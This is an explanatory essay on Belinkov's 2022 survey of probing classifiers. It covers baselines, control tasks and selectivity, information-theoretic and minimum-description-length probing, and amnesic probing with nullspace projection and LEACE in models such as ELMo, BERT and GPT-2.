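# Belinkov's survey "Probing Classifiers: Promises, Shortcomings, and Advances" (2022)

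## The survey and the experiment it examines

Probing is a method for studying what information a neural network's activations hold. A researcher takes a network trained for a task such as translation, runs sentences through it, and records its activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The researcher then trains a second, usually much smaller model to predict some fact about each sentence, such as the tense of its main verb, from those numbers alone. If the second model predicts tense well on new sentences, the numbers carry information about tense. Researchers have disagreed since the late 2010s about whether anything more follows.

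Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2022) reviews that disagreement in 13 pages. Yonatan Belinkov, a computer scientist at the Technion in Haifa, posted a first preprint in February 2021. The journal *Computational Linguistics* accepted his final manuscript (2021) that September and published it in March 2022 as a "squib", its name for a very short article. Under the journal's *Submission Guidelines*, a squib may have eight pages of content plus references, and may be accepted because it shows that a widely used method is flawed. Belinkov had helped to make probing widely used by co-writing several early papers on it, and some of the wording he questions in the survey is his own.

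### Representations and probes

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns the vector of numbers it receives into a new vector for the next layer. The *representation* of an input at a given layer is the vector of activations that layer produces. It may stand for a single word or a whole sentence, and it typically has hundreds or thousands of entries, none of them labeled with a meaning.

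A *probe*, or probing classifier, is a separate model that predicts a property from a network's representations. The researcher freezes the network under study, so training the probe doesn't change it. A linear probe, also called logistic regression, computes softmax(Wh + b) in the form given in Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). It multiplies the representation h by a matrix of learned weights W and adds a learned offset b to get one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Each score is a weighted sum of activations plus an offset, so a linear probe can separate two classes cleanly only if a flat boundary divides them. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) has at least one layer of nonlinear units between the representation and the scores, so it can also learn curved boundaries. For example, if a word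 is a noun exactly when one of two activations is high and the other is low, an MLP can learn that rule but a linear probe cannot.

Researchers still use this method on much larger networks. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on detecting security flaws in code with compressed language models, describes the typical setup as a linear probe after each layer, trained to predict something as simple as the number of lines in a piece of code. But much of the evidence Belinkov reviews comes from two language models from 2018, ELMo and BERT, which are tiny by current standards. ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a recurrent network that reads text in both directions and gives each word a vector that depends on its context. BERT, from Google, is a transformer, in which every word's vector can draw on every other word's. It learned by filling in words blanked out of ordinary text.

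### The experiment in symbols

Belinkov describes the experiment formally because, in his view, it has more parts than it seems to. His example starts with a sentiment model, the *original model* f, which reads a text x and predicts a label ŷ, such as positive or negative. Its developers trained it on an *original dataset*, D_O, of texts with their correct sentiment labels y. Belinkov writes the model's measured performance at predicting sentiment as PERF(f, D_O).

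Now a researcher wants to know whether the model has picked up anything about parts of speech. This takes a second collection of texts, the *probing dataset* D_P, whose words carry part-of-speech tags z. The researcher runs these texts through the frozen model and collects the representations at some layer l, written f_l(x). The probe g learns to map f_l(x) to a predicted tag ẑ on one portion of D_P, and the researcher tests it on the rest. The resulting accuracy is

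PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P).

This second stage does not use the sentiment labels. The procedure does not test whether the sentiment model would behave differently if the part-of-speech information were missing.

Papers usually report the accuracy as a fact about f. Results from *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) show why the other three arguments belong in the formula. They probed sentence vectors for several properties, including the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, sorted into eight classes. With an MLP probe and a recurrent network trained to translate English into French, accuracy on tree depth was 51.7%. Replacing the MLP with a linear probe, which changes only g, lowered it to 45.7%. Changing f while keeping the MLP and the translation data gave 42.4%; the network now built its sentence vector from its last state instead of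 taking the largest value in each dimension across all the words. Accuracy was 41.6% when the first network was trained on pairs of sentences labelled for whether one follows from the other, instead of on translations. That last comparison changes the original task along with D_O, as such comparisons usually do.

The probing dataset matters just as much. Long sentences tend to have deep trees, so in an ordinary sample of text a probe could predict depth well just by detecting length. Conneau and colleagues sampled their sentences to remove this correlation. A classifier given only sentence length then reached 18.1%, against 17.9% for always guessing the most common class. On a carelessly sampled D_P, the same probe and network might well have scored higher, and we would have learned less about grammar from the higher score.

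### Where probing came from

Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 papers, one by Arne Köhn and one by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues. Both trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever its context. Until then, researchers had mostly judged embeddings by how well a larger system performed with them, which is a crude test. In 2016, Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight extended the method to the hidden states of a neural translation system. Unlike some older translation systems, it had no built-in syntax, which raised the question of how much syntax it had learned.

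Adi, Kermany, Belinkov and colleagues (2016) then studied sentence vectors in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, complaining that almost nobody knew what such vectors captured. They tested for three basic properties: a sentence's length, which words it contained and the order of two of its words. They compared vectors from a recurrent network trained to reproduce its input with plain averages of word vectors. A classifier using the network's vectors placed sentences in one of eight length bands with 82% to 87% accuracy, where always guessing the most common band would have scored about 20%.

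The plain average of the word vectors did surprisingly well. It reached 45% to 65% on sentence length, even though averaging would seem to discard length. Adi and colleagues prefer a statistical explanation. The entries of word vectors scatter around zero, so averaging more of them produces a smaller vector, and a classifier can infer the number of words from the vector's size. The average also reached 70% on word order, against a baseline of 50%, despite containing no record of order. Some words tend to come before others in English, and the classifier could exploit that. So the first wave of probing included a case where a classifier could predict a property from a representation that hadn't stored it in any ordinary sense.

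Conneau and colleagues expanded the programme to ten tasks, from predicting sentence length to detecting swapped clauses, and released the data so that others could use it to compare networks. They also controlled the tasks more carefully. In the tense task, for example, the training and test sentences share no main verb forms, so a probe cannot succeed by memorising that "walked" is past.

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, had a more ambitious aim, which was to find out how a network solves its task. They studied a small recurrent network that read bracketed sums one symbol at a time and predicted the answer. It could do this in at least two ways. After reading "three" in "five minus ((two minus three) plus seven)", a solver that works bracket by bracket should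 hold −1, the value of the innermost bracket, while one that keeps a running total should hold 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict the bracket-by-bracket values from the network's hidden states and another to predict the running total. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the running-total probe's predictions correlated with the correct values at 0.95, and the bracket-by-bracket probe's at only 0.52. They concluded that the network follows something close to the running-total strategy, but noted that the fit was poor for expressions that nest to the right.

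Researchers working on images took up the same idea at about the same time. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Unlike the language researchers, they mostly had the probes predict the network's own target classes, so z was the same as y. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell at almost every layer they measured, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last.

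That result looks odd from the standpoint of information theory, as Alain and Bengio recognized. The network computes later layers from earlier ones, and a computation cannot add information about the correct class that its input lacked. Formally, for variables in a chain X → Y → Z, I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The image therefore holds at least as much information about its class as any layer does, but later layers represent that information in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. Belinkov notes that one can regard training a probe as estimating the mutual information between representation and property. With a linear probe this estimate can be very poor, as the 99% error on raw images illustrates.

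### How researchers read a good score

Probing was meant to make opaque vectors easier to understand, one simple property at a time, and to a fair degree it did. Belinkov criticizes the conclusions drawn from it. In a series of footnotes, he quotes inconsistent explanations from early papers, including his own, of what a successful probe had shown.

Papers that use probes make claims of quite different strength. In 2016, Allyson Ettinger and colleagues described testing for extractability. In 2017, Belinkov and co-authors treated the probe's performance as a "proxy to the quality of the extracted representations". Conneau and colleagues inferred that a network was storing "readable tense information", and Hupkes and colleagues wrote that high accuracy indicates that the network computes the information. A property is extractable, or *decodable*, if some probe can predict it from the representation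 better than a suitable baseline. The quality of a representation depends on what one wants it for. The strongest claim is that the original model *uses* the information, meaning that changing or removing it inside the model would change the output in the relevant way. For example, parts of speech might be perfectly decodable from a sentiment model that doesn't use them.

Belinkov quotes a warning from Hupkes and colleagues that a more complex probe may find features "that are not actually used by the network", and mentions the common belief that a linear probe avoids this danger. The original warning was narrower, concerning a possible later study of the network's gates, the components that control how much of its memory it keeps. Hupkes and colleagues thought that study would need a nonlinear probe. For the hidden states, they chose a linear probe so that it would merely read information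 out instead of computing it. They thought it reasonable to expect a linear probe to find what the network had computed in its hidden layer, because the output layer reads that layer directly. That argument is about one small network and does not automatically apply to a middle layer of BERT, which has many nonlinear layers after it.

Low probe accuracy raised the same difficulty. Hupkes and colleagues took it to suggest that the information is absent. Adi and colleagues began from the same premise but qualified it, saying that the property is at least not encoded in a useful way. A result from Conneau and colleagues supports this qualification. They trained a network to reproduce its input sentence from a single vector, which presumably has to preserve the words. Yet a probe identified which of 1,000 words the sentence contained only 17.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for a network of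 the same design with random, untrained weights. They guessed that training had stored the words in a more complicated form that their probe could not easily read, and no better explanation is obvious.

### From the first preprint to the published text

Belinkov's position shifted a little during 2021. The February preprint was subtitled "Promises, Shortcomings, and Alternatives", but the final version changed "Alternatives" to "Advances", which better suits a method being improved than one being replaced. He also added the section on promises, the source of most of the history above, and now asked directly, "Does model f use the information discovered by probe g?" His closing advice became concrete, with particular checks for particular purposes. Between acceptance and publication, he also changed methodological "weaknesses" to "limitations" in the abstract.

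The survey then discusses five shortcomings of probing. Researchers lack agreed comparisons and controls for a probe's accuracy, and they disagree about which classifier to use. Probes show correlation, but researchers often want to establish causation. The datasets only approximate the tasks researchers care about, and researchers must choose in advance which properties to look for.

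## Judging a probe's accuracy: baselines, controls and the choice of probe

Belinkov begins his list of shortcomings by asking whether an imaginary probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. Two real scores close to this one show why it needs to be compared with a baseline. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained MLP probes on GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. One probe sorted names and similar phrases into 18 types, such as organisations and dates, with 88.4% accuracy. Another judged whether two phrases refer to the same thing, with 87.1% accuracy. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 15.9% on the first task and 78.3% on the second.

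### Baselines and skylines

The weakest baseline worth reporting is to always guess the most common answer. A stronger one comes from training the probe on simpler representations, such as static word embeddings, to see what the original model adds to the words themselves. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, tagged words with their parts of speech just by looking them up in the training data, and got 86% right in English, so Belinkov's 87.8 would be a poor score on that task.

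Researchers can also train the probe on a copy of the original model with random weights, which keeps the architecture but removes everything the model learned. On the random copy of GPT-2, the MLP probe still reached 35.9% on phrase types, more than twice the score from always giving the most common answer. An untrained network transforms its input but preserves much of the information in it. Conneau and colleagues found that an untrained network can even beat a trained one on word content.

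Belinkov calls upper bounds on a probe's accuracy "skylines". They include human performance, the best published result on the task, and the accuracy of a dedicated model trained to predict the property directly from the text. A probe with 87.8% accuracy is close to the upper bound if people reach only 90% on the task. But if a dedicated model reaches 99%, the representation has lost some of the information needed to predict the property or holds it in a form the probe can't use.

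### Control tasks and selectivity

None of these comparisons directly measures how much the probe itself learned. A probe trained on tens of thousands of tagged sentences might recognise each word from its vector and memorise the word's usual tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019) set out to measure this capacity to memorise in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

A control task is a version of the probing task that a probe can solve only by memorising. Hewitt and Liang built one for part-of-speech tagging from a corpus of English news text. They assigned each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random, drawing common tags more often, and gave every occurrence of the word that tag whatever the context. "Walk", for example, might be labelled a preposition throughout. Because these labels don't depend on grammar, the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. It can only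 guess the tags of words missing from the training data.

They trained the same kind of probe on the real and the random tags. The difference in accuracy is the probe's *selectivity*, which Belinkov writes as

SEL = PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P) − PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P,Rand),

where D_P,Rand is the relabelled probing dataset. These are the results on the first layer of ELMo, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
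|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank limited to 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP scores 97.3% on real tags and the linear probe 97.2%, but the MLP can also learn arbitrary tags for almost the whole vocabulary, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain such probes, but here it made selectivity slightly worse. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better and barely reduced accuracy.

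A linear probe is not always enough. Hewitt and Liang also had probes find each word's grammatical head, the word it depends on. In the control version, each word type always attaches to itself, to the first word or to the last word, chosen at random. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words by a weighted product of their vectors, reached 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7, but its table lists that figure for the version with dropout.) An MLP reached 92.3% with a selectivity of −0.7, meaning it was more accurate on the control task than on the real one. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher may still want an MLP here, since a bilinear probe seems unable to extract some information about grammatical trees.

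Selectivity also changed a comparison between ELMo's layers. Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech better from the first layer than from the second. The linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Word identity is apparently easier to read from the first layer, and it helps a great deal with tagging. With an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, the probe scored 96.3%, nearly as much as on the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Someone going by accuracy alone might have concluded that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

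A layer can be more selective simply because it retains less information about word identity, so the second layer's higher selectivity doesn't show that it represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang offer their reading as an alternative hypothesis, and the evidence supports it only as a hypothesis.

### The case for the most accurate probe

The following year, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for restrained probes. They started from the view of probing as an estimate of the mutual information between a representation h and a property z:

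I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z | h).

H(z) is the uncertainty about the property, and H(z | h) is what remains of it given the representation. Computing the second term would take the true probabilities, which nobody has. A probe supplies estimated probabilities q, and its average loss, the cross-entropy, equals

H_q(z | h) = H(z | h) + KL(p ‖ q).

The last term is the average distance between the true probabilities p and the probe's estimates, and it is never negative. So

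I(z; h) ≥ H(z) − H_q(z | h).

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound. A deliberately weak probe underestimates the information in the representation. Pimentel and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex. They call it a false dichotomy to ask, as Hewitt and Liang did, whether the representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has learned the task.

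The argument then leads somewhere awkward. Suppose that BERT gives every word in every sentence a different vector, which is close to certain when the vectors contain real numbers. Then one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors. As in Alain and Bengio's image network, the computation cannot add information, and because it is reversible it cannot remove any either. Hence

I(z; BERT(s)) = I(z; s),

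where s is the sentence. BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about parts of speech as the plain text does. The proof uses nothing that BERT learned, so it applies equally to an untrained network that keeps its inputs distinct. A perfect probe would measure how predictable tags are in English and would be no help in comparing models.

I think this is the most useful result in the dispute, because it shows that "is the information present?" is the wrong question to ask about a contextual representation. The answer is the same for any model that gives different inputs different representations. Models differ in how easily a probe of limited size, trained on limited data, can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues drew the same lesson and urged researchers to define ease of extraction properly, but did not attempt a definition themselves.

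They also criticised control tasks directly. Real words are ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb), but a control task gives each word one tag, so a lookup table solves it about as well as anything can. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to be solved by memorisation. It is harder to answer the objection that selectivity penalises probes for memorising words, since remembering words is a large part of knowing a language.

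As a replacement, Pimentel and colleagues proposed *control functions*. A control function c acts on the representation and discards some of what it holds, and the *gain* is the information lost:

G = I(z; h) − I(z; c(h)).

Their main control function replaced each BERT vector with a static fastText embedding of the same word, so that the gain measured what context adds. They trained 50 MLPs for each estimate and kept the best. For English parts of speech, the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total uncertainty. The gain was positive in five of the eleven languages they tested and negative in the other six, reaching −4.2% in Turkish. A true gain cannot be negative, since c(h) is computed from h. The probes had learned less from BERT's vectors than from the static ones, so even the best of 50 was too far from perfect for the theory to describe the results.

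Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, agreed in part with each side. They consider Hewitt and Liang's distinction valid, because a low cross-entropy can come from high mutual information or from a probe that fits the true probabilities closely. They also showed that gain and selectivity, if selectivity is measured in cross-entropy, have errors of nearly the same form. With perfect randomisation, the two measures differ only by terms that don't affect the choice of probe.

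Belinkov reports that selectivity and gain are almost equivalent in theory and in practice, but the practical evidence is weaker than that suggests. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 is perfect agreement. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlated no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. That comparison could equally mean that all these measures are noisy.

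### Measuring ease of extraction

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had already proposed a measure of effort. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the representations predict the labels well, she can compress the labels. A label to which the probe gives probability q takes −log₂ q bits to send. Bob also needs the probe, so a complicated probe makes the message longer. The *description length* is the total number of bits needed to send the labels and the probe.

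Their "online" version avoids sending the probe. Alice sends a first small block of labels uncompressed, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses hers to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end:

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(z from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | h from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1.

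Here t₁ to t_S are the ends of the S blocks, and θᵢ are the weights of the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. If the pattern is easy to find, the probe learns it from few examples and starts saving bits early, so the code is short.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a larger MLP. On ELMo's lowest layer, which holds word vectors without context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the real tags took 173 kilobits to send, while the random ones took 302. The probe could learn both, but it needed far more data to learn the random tags. At this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. In a blog post on the method, Voita (2020) also objects to tuning probes for selectivity, because a probe tuned to fail one control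 task may no longer be reasonable for other tasks.

The ranking of the two ELMo layers by description length depends on whether the control is included. The real tags took 96 kilobits to encode from the first layer and 115 from the second, so the first layer is better on this measure. Subtracting these from the code lengths for random tags gives 419 and 602 kilobits, which favors the second layer, as selectivity did. The plain description length suits a researcher who wants to know how easily tags can be extracted by any means, including word identity. The difference from the control is useful for measuring how much easier real tags are to extract than arbitrary ones.

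In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) built the amount of data into the definition of information. They replaced the true probabilities with the beliefs of a learner trained on N labelled examples, and measured how much the representation improves its predictions. This quantity starts at zero and can turn negative if the learner overfits. Unlike ordinary mutual information, it can increase when a text is processed. With unlimited data and a suitable learner, it converges to ordinary mutual information, so the result that BERT holds no more information than the sentence is a limiting case. In their experiments, BERT's large vectors hurt prediction when labelled data was very scarce.

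A probe's accuracy and complexity can also be measured separately. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues plot many probes by accuracy and complexity, and keep those that no other probe beats on both. These probes form the Pareto frontier, and the area under it is a summary score for the representation. Their measures of complexity include how well a probe memorises shuffled labels and the overall size of a linear probe's weights.

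Both ends of the plot are misleading. Among the simplest linear probes, vectors that record only the word's identity beat BERT, because such a probe can't use much else. At the other end, finding the most accurate probe is ordinary research on part-of-speech tagging. Pimentel and colleagues thought the differences between representations were small because the task was easy, so they switched to parsing whole sentences. On that task, BERT's area in English was 0.57 and fastText's was 0.40. BERT also led in three of the other four languages, but not in Marathi.

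Some researchers avoid training a probe. Belinkov describes work that uses attention weights or the distances between word vectors to score how strongly each pair of words in a sentence is connected, then feeds the scores to a standard algorithm that builds a grammatical tree. Such a parameter-free probe cannot memorise anything because it has no weights to train, although Belinkov notes that the tree-building algorithm adds some complexity. Low accuracy is hard to interpret, because the model may encode grammar in a form that the scores miss.

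### Adapting control tasks

Li and colleagues found a problem with the control task. They had GPT-2 answer the probing question, steered by a learned prefix of artificial tokens, instead of training a separate classifier. This method tagged parts of speech with 94.3% accuracy on the trained model. On a copy with random weights it reached 13.1%, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, so it seemed to learn very little by itself. But on trained GPT-2 it scored 74.5% on the control task, which made it less selective than either a linear probe or an MLP.

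They then ran the control task on the random copy, where the prompting method's accuracy fell to 7.7% and the MLP's fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. If control accuracy depended only on the probe's capacity, it should have been the same on both models. The random tags are new to the model, but they depend on word identity, which is easy to read from a trained model's representations. Control accuracy thus reflects both the probe and the representation, so selectivity is safer for comparing probes on one representation than for comparing representations. The random-model test has a weakness too. Li and colleagues suggest that noise in an untrained network may stop the prefix from working at all.

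Belinkov cautions that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. Aduah and Meyer (2025) faced this limit in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*. They built a control task for parts of speech in six languages and found positive selectivity at every layer in every language except Igbo. For the topics of news articles, they compared against an untrained network instead, and they did much the same for names, which can span several words.

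A control doesn't have to involve words. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied two small open models that reason step by step in writing. They copied single hidden states from the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether it answered correctly. Linear probes then predicted this outcome from the copied state. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.836. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen successful state above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

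Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore assigned control labels by position instead of by word. In one control, all states at the same position share a random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The average selectivities were 0.221 and 0.284 respectively, so position explains only part of the result. But because the second control mixes labels from different questions, a probe could still show selectivity by detecting easy questions, without detecting anything about the individual state.

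## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

Even if a probe passes every check on its accuracy, the original model may not use the property the probe predicts. Researchers mostly assumed in early papers that it did. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of probing. Researchers train the probe separately, after the model has been trained, so a good score shows only a correlation.

Belinkov cites mixed evidence on whether models use the properties that probes find. Eva Vanmassenhove and colleagues found in 2017 that a translation model's encoder held information about tense, some of which was lost in the translations. But Charles Lovering and colleagues reported in 2021 that a model's predictions tend to follow a property more when it is easier to extract, as measured by description length.

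### Models that have no use for the property

One way to test the assumption is to train a model that cannot benefit from a property, then probe for it anyway. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) did this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. The task they trained models on was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, a standard dataset for the task, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in this *control dataset*, so it cannot help a model tell the three answers apart. They trained a comparison model on an equally large random sample of MultiNLI, where tense does vary.

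They then probed both models for tense, using new sentences in both tenses. With a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence, the probe scored 82.8% on the control model and 82.9% on the comparison model, where guessing gives 50%. The gap stayed below three points for three other networks and for two other properties, the number of the subject and of the object. An automatic parser had picked out the past-tense pairs, and its labels matched those of the probing dataset only 89% of the time. Some present-tense sentences were therefore probably included among those pairs, but they are unlikely to explain scores this close.

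Most of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, rather than from training on the inference task. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead and trained on all of MultiNLI, probe accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Probe accuracy was 83.7% for a model that only adds up pretrained word vectors.

The remaining information isn't evidence that the model uses it either. Without pretrained vectors, the probe scored 63.1% on the control model and 63.8% on its comparison model, both above chance. An artificial task showed the same thing more clearly. The model had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. The letter "c" appeared at random later in half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller representations kept less of this information.

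A control dataset requires training a new model, so it can show in general that probe accuracy is a poor guide to what models use, but it cannot show whether an existing model such as BERT uses tense. To test that, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they change a representation during the model's computation to see how the output changes.

### Changing or removing the property

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, intervened in a recurrent language model that had to choose between verb forms such as "chases" and "chase". The choice is hard when nouns of the opposite number come between the subject and the verb. A probe on the upper layer's memory cell identified the correct number 91% of the time when the model went on to choose the right verb, but only 65% of the time when it chose the wrong one. In the 65% group, the model's encoding of number often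 started to go wrong at the subject itself.

Giulianelli and colleagues ran the model on each sentence up to the subject, used the probes' gradients to shift its activations towards the correct grammatical number, and then continued through the sentence. Without this intervention, the model chose the right verb in 78.1% of ordinary sentences and 70.7% of nonsense sentences with the same grammar. With it, the model chose the right verb much more often, while its general language modelling barely changed. The improvement alone is not surprising, because the researchers supplied the correct number, but it does mean that changing the activations in the direction the probes found affects the later computation.

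Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked the opposite question: does the model get worse when a property is gone? They deleted properties with *iterative nullspace projection*. The first step is to train a linear classifier to predict the property. The second is to remove from every representation the part that the classifier reads. If the classifier reads a single direction w of length 1, the new representation is

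h′ = h − (w · h)w,

and the classifier's score on h′ no longer varies. A new classifier trained on h′ may still find weaker traces, so the procedure removes those too, and repeats until a classifier does at most one point better than always giving the most common answer.

Deleting anything from a representation may lower accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. As a second check, they gave the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the loss. The results here are for BERT's last layer, whose representations have 768 dimensions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly because the words were visible in its input.

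| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

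The result for coarse parts of speech is fairly convincing. Removing information about them lowered accuracy by 32 points, while random removal lowered it by 4, and giving the labels back restored the loss. When BERT had to fill in hidden words instead, it made the kind of errors one would expect. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns, and in one sentence BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". Information about where phrases start was also easy to decode, but removing it did no harm.

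The dependency result is the weakest evidence, though it looks the most dramatic. Removing 738 of 768 dimensions destroys nearly everything, and accuracy fell to 12.3% even when the dimensions were chosen at random. In the test with hidden words, the count of removed directions reached 820, more than 768 because it adds up the directions from every round. Targeted and random removal both gave 4.67% accuracy in that test.

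Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six data points are too few to settle much. Belinkov presents these two studies as reaching contrary conclusions, with Giulianelli and colleagues finding that probes can identify features a model uses and Elazar and colleagues finding that they do not always do so. Both can be right, since BERT seems to use parts of speech when predicting words but doesn't seem to use phrase boundaries at its last layer.

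Belinkov describes two related methods from 2021. Mycal Tucker and colleagues used a probe's gradients to create "counterfactual" representations, in which a grammatical property takes a different value, and measured the effect on other properties. CausaLM, by Amir Feder and colleagues, continues training the original model against a classifier for the unwanted property, while a second classifier helps preserve chosen other properties. It then compares the changed model with the original to estimate how much the property matters for a later task.

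### Whether removal hits its target

Amnesic probing relies on a probe to locate the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the probe will often also use features correlated with the property. They prove that this can happen even when the property's own features allow perfect accuracy and sit in separate dimensions from everything else, so that the correlated features don't improve the probe's accuracy.

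The proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. Suppose a representation has two numbers, m for profession and p for gender, and the examples nearest the gender boundary are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A probe that reads only p has a margin of 1. Weighing both numbers equally increases the margin to √2, so training produces that probe instead. Nullspace projection removes the direction this probe uses, turning (m, p) into ((m − p)/2, (p − m)/2). Both examples move to (0, 0), where a classifier that predicts profession from m alone cannot tell them apart. An example at (1, 3) moves to (−1, 1), so the sign of m changes and the classifier gets the profession wrong.

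Kumar and colleagues checked this on classifiers trained on data where the property never varied, as in a control dataset, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal, repeated projection eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. Under amnesic probing, this would have counted as evidence that the classifier used negation. Comparing with random directions does little to prevent this mistake, because removing a random direction is unlikely to damage the correlated features as much as removing the direction found by a slanted probe.

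Later methods remove much less. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the BERT experiments with two of these methods. For each class, mean projection removes one direction, which is the difference between that class's average representation and the average of all the other classes. LEACE provably removes everything a linear classifier could use. The table gives word prediction accuracy after each removal, with the accuracy after removing equally many random directions in brackets. Accuracy was 94.1% before any removal.

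| Method | Dependency | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In this rerun, nullspace projection used 779 projections for dependencies and 765 for fine parts of speech, and random removal did more damage than targeted removal in both cases. The newer methods removed between 12 and 45 directions. Removing that many random directions did almost nothing, so the drops that remain with the newer methods are much better evidence that BERT uses these properties. These drops are also far smaller. Removing coarse parts of speech caused a loss of 4 to 7 points here, compared with 32 in the original study.

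The size of the effect still depends on the method. Removing dependency information lowers performance by 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, although a probe for dependencies does equally badly after either. These methods also do not fully answer Kumar and colleagues' objection. If profession helps to predict gender, no method can remove every linear trace of gender without altering the information about profession. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also did not repeat the phrase-boundary experiments, for which the original data was unavailable.

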